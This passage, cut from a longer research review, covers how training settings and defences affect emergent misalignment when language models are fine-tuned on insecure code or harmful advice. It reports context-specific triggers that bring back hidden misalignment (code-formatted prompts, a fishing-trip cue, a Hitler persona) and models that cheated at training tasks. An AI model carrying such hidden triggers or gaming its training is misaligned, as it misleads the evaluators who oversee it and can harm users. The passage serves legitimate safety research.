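On photographs without a patch, the network with the large initial learning rate reached 87.6% accuracy and the one with the small rate reached 69.9%. The small-rate network had learned the patch almost at once. Small-rate training on ordinary photographs gave about 83% accuracy with all 50,000 and 65% with only 10,000, so 69.9% was closer to what the network could learn from a fifth of the photographs. Large-rate training on all the ordinary photographs gave about 90%, so the patch lowered the large-rate network's accuracy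 only a little.

The team also added random noise inside the small-rate network and reduced the noise over time. Accuracy on photographs without a patch rose from 69.9% to 81.4%. Noise seems to explain much of the large rate's benefit, though accuracy remained below that of the large-rate network.

The two explanations differ on when a large learning rate suppresses the incidental feature. In Barsbey and colleagues' account, the network learns the feature early at every rate, and large updates later remove it. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, a large rate keeps the network from learning the patch until the rate drops. Both could be right, because colour is a simple feature, while Li, Wei and Ma designed the patches to be hard to separate with a linear rule.

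Li, Wei and Ma's theory also gives no general reason to expect large rates to favour what the trainers intended. If the incidental feature were the one that a linear rule can fit, a large rate would lead the network to learn it first. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, the incidental feature was the easier one, but large rates still helped, apparently because relying on that feature increased the loss on some examples in the data.

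### Stopping early in language models

The main evidence on training length in language models comes from the models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code. They saved snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, during each run of about 40 steps. At each checkpoint they measured how much of the coding behaviour the model had learned and how its answers to the unfinished sentences compared with those of a copy trained on secure code.

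They measured task learning on new examples of the same insecure code patterns, using

task progress = (S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_final)

where S is the code security score at that checkpoint, S₀ is the score before fine-tuning and S_final is the score at the end. A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference in alignment from the secure-code copy was not statistically significant. Seven runs ended with significant misalignment:

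| Model | Run | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. The DeepSeek-V3.1 chat model had learned almost all of the task within eight steps, or about 1,000 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein call the later misalignment a result of overtraining, but each run made only one pass through the data, so the models were still seeing new examples when the misalignment appeared.

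Calling these checkpoints "safe" may overstate the result, since a small but real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The results also depend on choosing the checkpoint after seeing its alignment scores, so a developer would have to test for misalignment during training, using questions that happen to reveal it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason for caution about timing. They put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning and tracked their behaviour throughout. Both the misalignment and the recovery were very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared once the team controlled for differences in answer length.

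### When spread follows the task and when it comes with it

Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns, which they regard as ends of a spectrum. In "Solve-Then-Generalize", the model learns the narrow task first, and the behaviour spreads only with further training. In "Generalize-First", the model learns the narrow task and the broader behaviour together, as if it were learning something general, such as "be deceptive", of which insecure code is one example. Early stopping prevents the spread only in the first pattern.

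Of the 13 insecure-code runs that reduced truthfulness, early stopping could have prevented the drop in 11, with the models still learning an average of 99% of the task. In the other two runs, truthfulness had already fallen when one model had learned 5.9% of the task and the other had learned none of it.

The pattern seems to vary even within a single model, and can depend on both the random seed and the behaviour being measured. In the DeepSeek base model's first run, truthfulness held up until the model had learned the whole task. In its second run, the model lost truthfulness as it learned the task, but its answers to the unfinished sentences stayed safe until it had learned 98.5% of the task.

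The late spread is slightly surprising if, as the simplicity argument suggests, the broad rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. One possible explanation is that the model learns a general tendency from the start, but some prompts need more of it than others before the answer changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coding answer becomes insecure once the tendency reaches 1, while earlier safety training keeps other answers from changing until it reaches 4. The task score would then reach its maximum long before misalignment appeared elsewhere, even though the model was learning only one thing. A checkpoint that appears safe could already contain a weaker form of the tendency.

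Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with hostile instructions give mixed support for this. They gave early-stopped versions of two models system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) designed to bring out misbehaviour. With an "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained one, so early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change. Across three hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the secure-code copy and 52% to 53% for the fully trained one, so in this model early stopping seems mostly to have hidden the behaviour.

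Medical training, which made all 12 open models misaligned on the unfinished sentences, left much less room for early stopping. One model had no safe checkpoint, and in the other 11 the last safe one came within the first four steps. At that checkpoint, the training loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its eventual fall, and at most 72.4%.

These percentages measure the fall in loss rather than success at the task, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for code. A model might give convincingly bad medical advice well before its loss has fallen 90% of the way. The gap between the datasets is still large, and some of it is probably because the medical data and the unfinished sentences overlap in subject. Many of the sentences are also about what someone should do, which is close to giving advice, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads most readily to prompts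 with the same task as the training data.

Truthfulness was easier to preserve after medical training. Seven models became less truthful, and in four of them early stopping could have prevented this while still achieving at least 90% of the fall in training loss. (Schreiber and Goldstein report four of six because they leave out a model with no safe checkpoint.) The same training run can therefore have a good stopping point for preventing one kind of spread but not another.

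### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. They reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The difference in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on their ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

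They chose the low rate to slow training enough to avoid the late stage in which misalignment appears. If so, lowering the rate works like stopping early, as the arithmetic about ηT would suggest. They also say a lower rate might help a model find a narrower solution, but one run at one reduced rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 97.7% rules out the simplest objection, that the model had failed to learn the task. But when nearly every coding answer contains a security hole, the task score can hardly distinguish a moderate tendency to write insecure code from a strong one. A better comparison would include runs at the default learning rate that stopped at the same task score, but the service did not allow that.

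### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

Zhang and colleagues searched more directly for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some lowered it and then restarted at a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Sudden increases might, in principle, move the weights from one solution to another.

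With 24 general questions, the largest advantage that any run had over a run with higher training loss was 18.8 points on a 100-point harmlessness scale. The largest advantage was 4.1 points with 200 questions and 2.1 points on a separate set of 320 questions about harm. The 29 runs make 406 pairs, and the largest of 406 noisy differences will usually be above zero even if no schedule is better than another.

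Training loss, by contrast, predicted alignment well across the schedules, with a correlation of 0.75 with the harmlessness score on the 320 questions about harm. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along the same line relating in-domain and out-of-domain rates.

The search was limited to LoRA runs, and the team's published example training curves used learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, a threefold difference. Barsbey and colleagues often varied the rate by a factor of 100 or more. A much larger rate might have changed the path in ways that these schedules did not, though it might also have damaged the model.

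### Examples that could correct the wrong preference

The most plausible explanation for the difference between the two groups of results is what the training data penalized. In Barsbey and colleagues' data, usually between 2.5% and 10% of the examples contradicted the incidental feature. A network that relied on that feature made errors on those examples, and a large learning rate made the errors count for more. Li, Wei and Ma's data contained no contradictions, but 20% of the images had no patch, so a network that relied on the patch could only guess on those images.

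The insecure-code, medical and financial datasets had nothing comparable. A model that had learned "give harmful answers" made no errors on them, so a large learning rate had no error to magnify, and further training could only strengthen that rule. Earlier training was the main thing keeping the model's other answers harmless, so a low learning rate and a short run helped by keeping the weights close to their original values.

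A different explanation is that the language models had already been trained extensively, while most of the image classifiers started from random weights. Large steps could destroy good behaviour learned in that earlier training, which a new network does not yet have. This probably matters, but Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on photographs of celebrities, and it too did better at larger rates, with accuracy on the worst group ranging from 40.9% to 48.2%. The lowest rate was a thousandth of the highest, so some of the gain may reflect more learning. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that large rates always make a pretrained model generalize worse.

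The experiments also measured different things. The classifier studies measured which of two features a network used, while the language-model studies measured how far a behaviour spread. A large learning rate could improve the choice of feature without affecting how far a behaviour spreads. Repetition may matter too. The classifiers were trained on their exceptions many times, so a network with a low learning rate could memorize them, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein's models were trained on each example once.

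If the difference in data is the main reason, early stopping would also limit the spread of preferences that trainers want to generalize broadly. Honesty training on medical questions contains no examples that penalize "be honest about everything", just as the harmful medical data contain none that penalize broad harm. Stopping as soon as the model is honest about medicine might therefore leave it less honest elsewhere than a longer run would. None of these studies tested this possibility.

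Researchers could also test the explanation directly by fine-tuning a language model on harmful medical advice mixed with a few per cent of good answers on other topics, varying the learning rate widely, and comparing runs that give harmful medical answers equally often. If large learning rates work by magnifying errors on exceptions, they should reduce the spread of harmful answers to other topics when the training data includes the good answers, but not when it omits them.

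## Weight decay, low-rank updates and penalties for drift

Low learning rates and short runs seem to limit the spread of harmful behaviour by keeping a language model close to where it started. Trainers can also directly restrict how much a model changes by adding a penalty or constraint to training, which is called regularization. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, and LoRA limits the rank of the change to them. A KL penalty limits how far the output probabilities move, and an activation-distance penalty does the same for the network's internal activations.

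Weight decay, low-rank updates and drift penalties limit preferences only indirectly. Each limits some other quantity, such as weight size, and this keeps a preference narrow only if the broad version needs more of that quantity than the narrow version does. The opposite may be true for weight size, since Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment needs a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment.

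### Weight decay and the exceptions

Strong weight decay held the two-weight model near its early state, in which the incidental feature dominates. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in large networks, but also a condition under which strong decay helps a great deal.

They fine-tuned a 50-layer image network on the waterbird and hair-colour tasks. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird images showed a waterbird over land. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. The team compared it with training that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

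max_g (average loss in group g)

Each group is again a combination of label and incidental feature. At each step, the program gives more weight to groups with a high loss and then updates the network. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training objective | Weight penalty | Birds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Default | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Average loss | Strong | 21.3% | 37.8% |
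| Worst group's loss | Default | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Worst group's loss | Strong | 84.6% | 86.7% |

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the default. At the default strength, the networks fitted nearly every training image, including the exceptions, so no group had much loss left to reduce. A strong penalty prevents such a close fit, so the network makes some mistakes even on the training images. Under ordinary training, it made them on the exceptions, which are too few to affect the average loss much. Training accuracy for the worst group of birds was only 35.7%. Under the worst-group objective it was 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

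Strong weight decay therefore prevented the network from memorizing the exceptions, and what it did instead depended on the training objective. Barsbey and colleagues got good results from a weight penalty with ordinary training, but they reported the best penalty strength for each task, which may have been much weaker than this.

The worst-group method requires trainers to know the incidental feature and label it in the training data. The method also worked differently in a language model. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, a stronger weight penalty gave similar or worse results for the worst group. Stopping training early helped, but again mainly with the worst-group objective.

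### How weight decay can favour an incidental feature

Weight decay can increase a model's reliance on an incidental feature even when the intended feature predicts the label better. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses linear regression in which the label depends only on the intended feature, plus noise, and the incidental feature is correlated with the intended one. With plenty of data and no weight decay, the model barely relies on the incidental feature. As weight decay increases, this reliance rises and then falls back to zero.

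A small case shows why. Suppose each feature has variance 1, their correlation is α, and the label equals the intended feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, the best weights are

w_intended = (1 + λ − α²) / D

w_incidental = λα / D

where D = (1 + λ)² − α². For α = 0.8 this gives:

| Penalty λ | Intended weight | Incidental weight | Ratio of incidental to intended |
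|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Squaring makes the penalty larger for one large weight than for two medium ones, so the penalty tends to spread weight across correlated features. The incidental weight is small again at λ = 10, but only because both weights have shrunk. It is larger relative to the intended weight than at any smaller λ.

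Under certain assumptions about the data, the paper proves that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A trainer who chose the penalty by test error would therefore also get some reliance on the incidental feature. The paper also proves that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like penalized linear regression even when its penalty is zero. This may be one reason large networks rely on incidental features without weight decay.

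These results concern which feature a model uses. They leave open whether weight decay affects how far a behaviour spreads to new topics.

### Weight decay before and during fine-tuning

Weight decay in pretraining seems to affect how much a model later learns from fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including reasoning, common sense and refusing harmful requests. The usual strength is 0.1, but on the reasoning tasks, models pretrained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter did best with 1.0, and a model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter did best with 0.3.

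After pretraining, this last model predicted text slightly worse than the same model with the usual decay (a loss of 2.621 compared with 2.609), but it learned more from fine-tuning. Han and colleagues call this capacity to learn from further training "plasticity".

A more plastic model might be easier to give good values, but presumably also easier to corrupt. The study measured performance on the fine-tuning tasks, so it cannot show which of two tied preferences a plastic model would learn, or how broadly the model would generalize it. The study also found that linear classifiers could read the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the activations of models trained with heavier decay. If heavier decay makes features easier to extract in general, it could change which feature a model learns in fine-tuning, but it might help the incidental feature as much as the intended one.

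Weight decay has a different effect during LoRA fine-tuning because it shrinks the added matrices. The model is unchanged when these are zero, so decay pulls it back towards the original. At common settings the pull is tiny. At every step, the AdamW optimizer shrinks each trained weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Kaczér and colleagues used a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell steadily over about 340 steps. With these settings, decay shrinks the weights by about 0.02% in total.

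### Low-rank updates

Fine-tuning can make a network broadly misaligned even when the update has the lowest possible rank, which leaves the network very little room to change. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Turner, Soligo and others in which rank-1 LoRA, applied in only a few layers, produced emergent misalignment.

With rank 1, the two trained matrices are single vectors, a and b. If x is the input to a layer with weight matrix W, the output changes from Wx to

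Wx + b(a · x)

up to a constant factor. Every input receives a push in the same direction, b, and a · x determines how strong the push is. If b makes answers more harmful, the behaviour will stay within medicine only if a · x is close to zero for every other kind of question. A training set that contains nothing but medical questions gives the network no reason to learn such an a. The rank limits how many different changes the network can make, but says nothing about which inputs each change affects.

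### Penalties on outputs and activations

A KL penalty acts on the model's answers instead, by adding λ_KL · D_KL(θ, θ₀) to the usual loss L_CE(θ). At each position in the training text, D_KL compares the new model's probability p(v) for each possible next token v with the original model's probability p₀(v):

D_KL = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / p₀(v))

This is zero if the two models' predictions are identical, and large if the new model often produces tokens that the original gave very low probability.

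For a single token, one can work out where the penalty and the training example balance. Let p₀ be the original model's probability for the token in the training answer. The loss is lowest when the new probability p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + 1/(λp)

At λ = 0.1, a token that starts at a probability of 1% can still reach 99.6%, while one that starts at 0.000001% can reach only 54%, and an answer may need several tokens this unlikely in a row. The penalty therefore hardly affects answers that were plausible under the original model, but makes it difficult to learn answers that had almost no probability.

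An activation-distance penalty compares the two models at an earlier stage. Kaczér and colleagues used a version called LDIFS, which other researchers had designed to stop models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ_LDIFS · ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖²

The vector x_θ concatenates the model's activations at every fifth layer and every token of the training text. The penalty is the squared distance between this vector and the same vector for the original model.

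### Testing the defences on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared both penalties with three other defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They wanted a defence that would stop broad misalignment but still let the model learn whatever was in the customer's data, even a narrow bad habit.

The other defences were:

- Persona vectors. The team computed a vector e, the average difference between a model's activations when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. During training they added 5e to the activations at one layer, and afterwards they removed it.
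- Inoculation prompting. Every training example carried the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which the team left out afterwards.
- Mixed-in data. The team added ordinary questions with good answers, equal to 5% of the training set. They either drew these at random from a general dataset or selected them.

To select examples, they computed how well each good answer fitted an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones. The score was

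s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where each L is the average loss per token and ε is a small constant that keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than an aligned one does. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the team filtered these out. They never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset under test.

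They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples each time. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers to 24 general prompts and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general prompts, followed by the percentage for the training domain. An ideal defence would lower the first and leave the second unchanged.

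| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Activation distance | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vectors | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
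| 5% random good data | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| 5% selected good data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The selected data reduced misalignment on general questions by an average of 94% and left in-domain rates about the same as without a defence. Persona vectors reduced misalignment on those questions slightly more, by 97%, but usually impaired in-domain learning considerably. The KL penalty impaired in-domain learning to a similar degree. The activation-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested.

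Each figure comes from a single run. The in-domain rates also need care because the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent. Without a defence, 44% of the in-domain security answers were incoherent, which is why the in-domain rate for security could be lower than the general rate.

The pattern was broadly similar in a model with 32 billion parameters. The selected data reduced general misalignment by about 86%, and the KL penalty reduced it by about 93%. Inoculation prompting reduced it by about 80%, much more than in the small model. Persona vectors almost eliminated in-domain learning on medical advice, which fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

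### Does the KL penalty narrow the behaviour or only weaken it?

The table alone cannot settle this, because at λ = 0.1 the KL penalty lowered both rates. The team also tried weaker and stronger penalties:

| KL strength λ | Medical: general / in-domain | Code: general / in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 / 51.7 | 4.0 / 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 0.5 / 50.2 |
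| 0.1 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 5.7 |

With the penalty at 0.03, general misalignment after medical training fell by almost half, with no drop in the in-domain rate. The penalty also made the answers more coherent. Among coherent medical answers, the harmful share fell from 76% to 66%, so the model had learned the narrow behaviour a little less well. These results could reflect real narrowing, or the penalty could have weakened one general tendency, with answers on other topics returning to normal first.

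The selected data do better on this check. They reduced general misalignment by more than 90%, while the harmful share of coherent medical answers was 77% with them and 76% without. A weaker general tendency would not explain this pattern well.

### Harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues tested what else the defences blocked with an invented arithmetic task in which the operators exchange meanings. If plus means times, for example, 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with altered operators. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The other defences had little effect on accuracy. The KL penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

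The single-token calculation roughly predicts this, since a model that knows arithmetic gives almost no probability to "8" as the sum of 4 and 2. But a score of zero is lower than the calculation suggests, so the calculation may not be the whole explanation.

The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from zero to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. The answers were extracts from the passages, so the original model may have given the right words some probability even though it never produced an exact answer. A KL penalty may do little harm when a task adds to what a model has already learned, but a lot when the task contradicts it.

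A penalty for drift would help preserve a model's existing good values, but it would also make it harder to correct a value that the original model holds firmly.

The team also tested the defences under reinforcement learning, by training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1. With a persona vector it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, and a model that the vector pushes towards evil may produce few worth rewarding. Inoculation prompting and mixed-in data did not impede learning. The test covered only a harmless task, so it does not show whether any of these defences prevents misalignment under reinforcement learning.

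### Why a little good data goes a long way

Mixing in good data adds examples that the harmful datasets lacked, ones that distinguish a narrow rule from a broad one. About 270 good answers on other subjects are enough to penalize the broad rule, "give harmful answers". This is hardly regularization in the usual sense, since it doesn't change the loss function or the network.

This also explains why the good data barely affected in-domain learning. The narrow rule fits all the examples in the mixture, whereas a KL penalty on the training data penalizes every harmful medical answer, including those the narrow rule requires. The experiment used only one learning rate, so it does not show whether a large rate would increase the influence of such examples, as it seems to in image classifiers.

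### Supplying the bad trait during training

Persona vectors and inoculation prompting instead use a temporary vector or prompt to make the model behave badly during training. The harmful examples then produce less error, so the weights change less, for the same reason that the slower feature stayed weak in the two-weight model. When the trainers remove the vector or prompt, most of the bad behaviour should disappear.

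Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a LoRA adapter as a temporary source of the unwanted trait. They train the adapter on examples of that trait alone, freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. An adapter of the same size with random weights gave no protection, so the method depends on the first adapter having learned a trait.

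Riché and colleagues criticize earlier tests in which a model should learn a narrow bad habit without becoming broadly misaligned. A method that limits all generalization will score well on these tests, but developers rarely want that, because it would also stop good values from spreading. The researchers therefore used data with two traits that both generalize, one wanted and one unwanted. In one set-up, they trained a model on dangerous sports advice written in French, aiming for it to speak French everywhere without becoming misaligned.

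Over nine such set-ups, a KL penalty did worst of the four existing methods tested, even with the best of three strengths chosen each time. The penalty was computed on neutral text unrelated to the task, so it directly discourages any change outside the training domain. A trainer who used it while teaching honesty on medical questions might get a model that is honest on few other subjects.

On average, the adapters balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than the existing methods did, but the margins of error were too wide to say how much better. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but lost more of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Gated versions, which learn when to apply the adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but generally suppressed the unwanted one less.

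The adapters helped most clearly with traits that a prompt cannot bring out. In one test, every training answer was French text in a cipher unknown to the model. Inoculation prompting could not stop the model from learning the cipher, because no instruction could make it use the cipher beforehand. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French words.

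### Misalignment tied to particular contexts

Dubiński and colleagues object that several of these defences can hide misalignment rather than remove it. They tested mixed-in data, later training on good data, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the usual general questions, but misalignment returned when prompts resembled the training data.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the general questions. When a system prompt required the answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

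Training on the ordinary conversations penalized the rule "give harmful answers", but those conversations did not look like code, so the rule "give harmful answers when the prompt looks like code" still fitted every example. In another experiment, the good and bad examples were all recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. The resulting model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In both experiments, the feature that separated the bad examples from the good ones became the cue for misaligned answers.

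Few prompts make such a model misbehave, but when one does, the harm extends well beyond recipes or code to extreme views and dangerous advice. Someone who does not know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess what triggers it.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the objection applies most directly to the mixed-in data that did best in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues. Dubiński's team did not test KL penalties or persona vectors, so it is an open question whether those leave similar cues behind.

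The defences can still make misalignment less common when the cue is present. After a model trained on insecure code had received 10,000 good examples, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the Python prompt, though this was about ten times the rate without the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a larger effect in models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks. Later safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

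An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography and many ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same unusual format as those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. But when they used that prompt again after training, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many cases, although results varied widely between training runs.

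The problem was smaller when a model learned from answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. In one test with GPT-4.1, misalignment under that prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Riché and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in large-scale reinforcement learning. Models trained that way learn from their own reasoning and answers, which may partly explain the reduction.

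An inoculation adapter should leave fewer cues, since it is removed after training and users can't restore it through a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested this with system prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Models trained with inoculation prompting often became misaligned in response, while the basic adapter added no new cue in three set-ups. An automated search for other harmful prompts found none that worked better on the adapter-trained models than on the original model, though the team regard this as weak evidence. The gated versions, which kept more of the wanted trait, also responded to more of the cues.

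## Which settings change the spread and which only change the strength of learning

When a training setting lowers the rate of harmful answers on new topics, it may have narrowed the behaviour or only weakened it. To tell which, researchers need to know how far that rate normally falls when a model learns less. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this over many fine-tuning runs and found that, for each pair of topics, most runs fell close to a single line. A setting that only weakens learning moves a model along this line, while one that changes how broadly the behaviour spreads moves it off the line.

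### The probit scale

The line is straight only when the rates are converted to probits. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 16% has a probit of about −1. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 60% raises the probit by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

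If z_in and z_out are the probits of the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, the line is

z_out = α + β · z_in

where α is the intercept and β the generalization slope. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite probit, so the team used (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) as the rate when k of n answers showed the behaviour.

This example uses a slope of 0.6, typical of what they found for medical training and home-repair questions, and an invented intercept of −0.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, z_in is 1.28. The predicted z_out is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27, which corresponds to unsafe answers to 61% of home-repair questions. The table gives more predictions for this slope and for one that is 0.28 lower.

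| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.6 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 22% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% | 46% |
| 99% | 81% | 60% |

With the same intercept, a lower slope predicts less spread when the in-domain rate is above 50%, but more spread when it is below 50%. The slope alone therefore can't show that a setting keeps a behaviour from spreading.

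A single general tendency would produce exactly this kind of line. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a tendency t towards harm, and that a question gets a harmful answer once t passes that question's threshold. If the thresholds for a topic follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probit of the harmful rate is (t − μ)/σ. Eliminating t from the equations for two topics gives

z_out = (σ_in/σ_out) · z_in + (μ_in − μ_out)/σ_out

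Training harder raises t and moves the model along the line, but the slope and intercept depend only on the questions. Other mechanisms could produce straight lines, so a good fit doesn't prove that models have such a tendency.

### Five models and mostly one line

Mukherjee and colleagues borrowed the method from Miller and colleagues (2021), who found similar lines relating classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Mukherjee's team fine-tuned five open chat models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Falcon Mamba and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Unlike most language models, Falcon Mamba is not a transformer.

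Some runs trained models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. The team tested each model on the other topic and on cooking, home repair, computer security and social life, which gave ten pairs of training and test topics. Other runs trained models on sycophantic answers, which agree with whatever the user believes, to legal or medical questions. These runs gave eight pairs.

The team tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01, LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, and full fine-tuning. They also varied the number of epochs (one to three), batch size (8 to 64 examples), weight decay (0 to 0.1) and dataset size (2,048 to 6,144 examples), but only on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They discarded a model's result on a topic if a quarter or more of its answers on that topic were incoherent.

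When the updates covered all layers, runs with very different settings fell near the same line. The main comparison covers 14 of the 18 pairs. In each, a single line for all five models accounted for at least about 90% of the variation in out-of-domain probits. A low learning rate reduced unsafe answers about home repair, but it also reduced unsafe medical answers by roughly the amount the line predicts.

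For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical advice, the team also fitted separate lines for different settings. On any one test topic, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and by at most 0.13 across weight-decay values. These differences are small but not negligible. At an in-domain rate of 90%, with the intercept unchanged, lowering the slope by 0.13 would reduce an out-of-domain rate of 50% to about 43%.

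The weight-decay result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the pull on the weights was again tiny. At a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest decay tested would shrink the weights by at most about 0.13% over a standard run of 128 steps. The experiment shows that weight decay at ordinary fine-tuning strengths has little effect on the slope, but not what much stronger decay would do. The LoRA result is more informative, because ranks from 1 to 256 restrict an update by very different amounts.

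Settings with similar slopes could still have different intercepts. A setting that lowered the intercept would reduce spread at every in-domain rate. The pooled lines fit closely, which suggests that no setting lowered it much, because runs with different intercepts would have scattered around the lines. Small differences could easily go unnoticed.

The choice of judge changed the rates much more than it changed the slopes. In-domain rates reached 98% under the team's own instructions but only 25% under the rubric from the original emergent misalignment study. For medical training and home-repair questions, the slopes were between about 0.56 and 0.70 under three combinations of judge and instructions.

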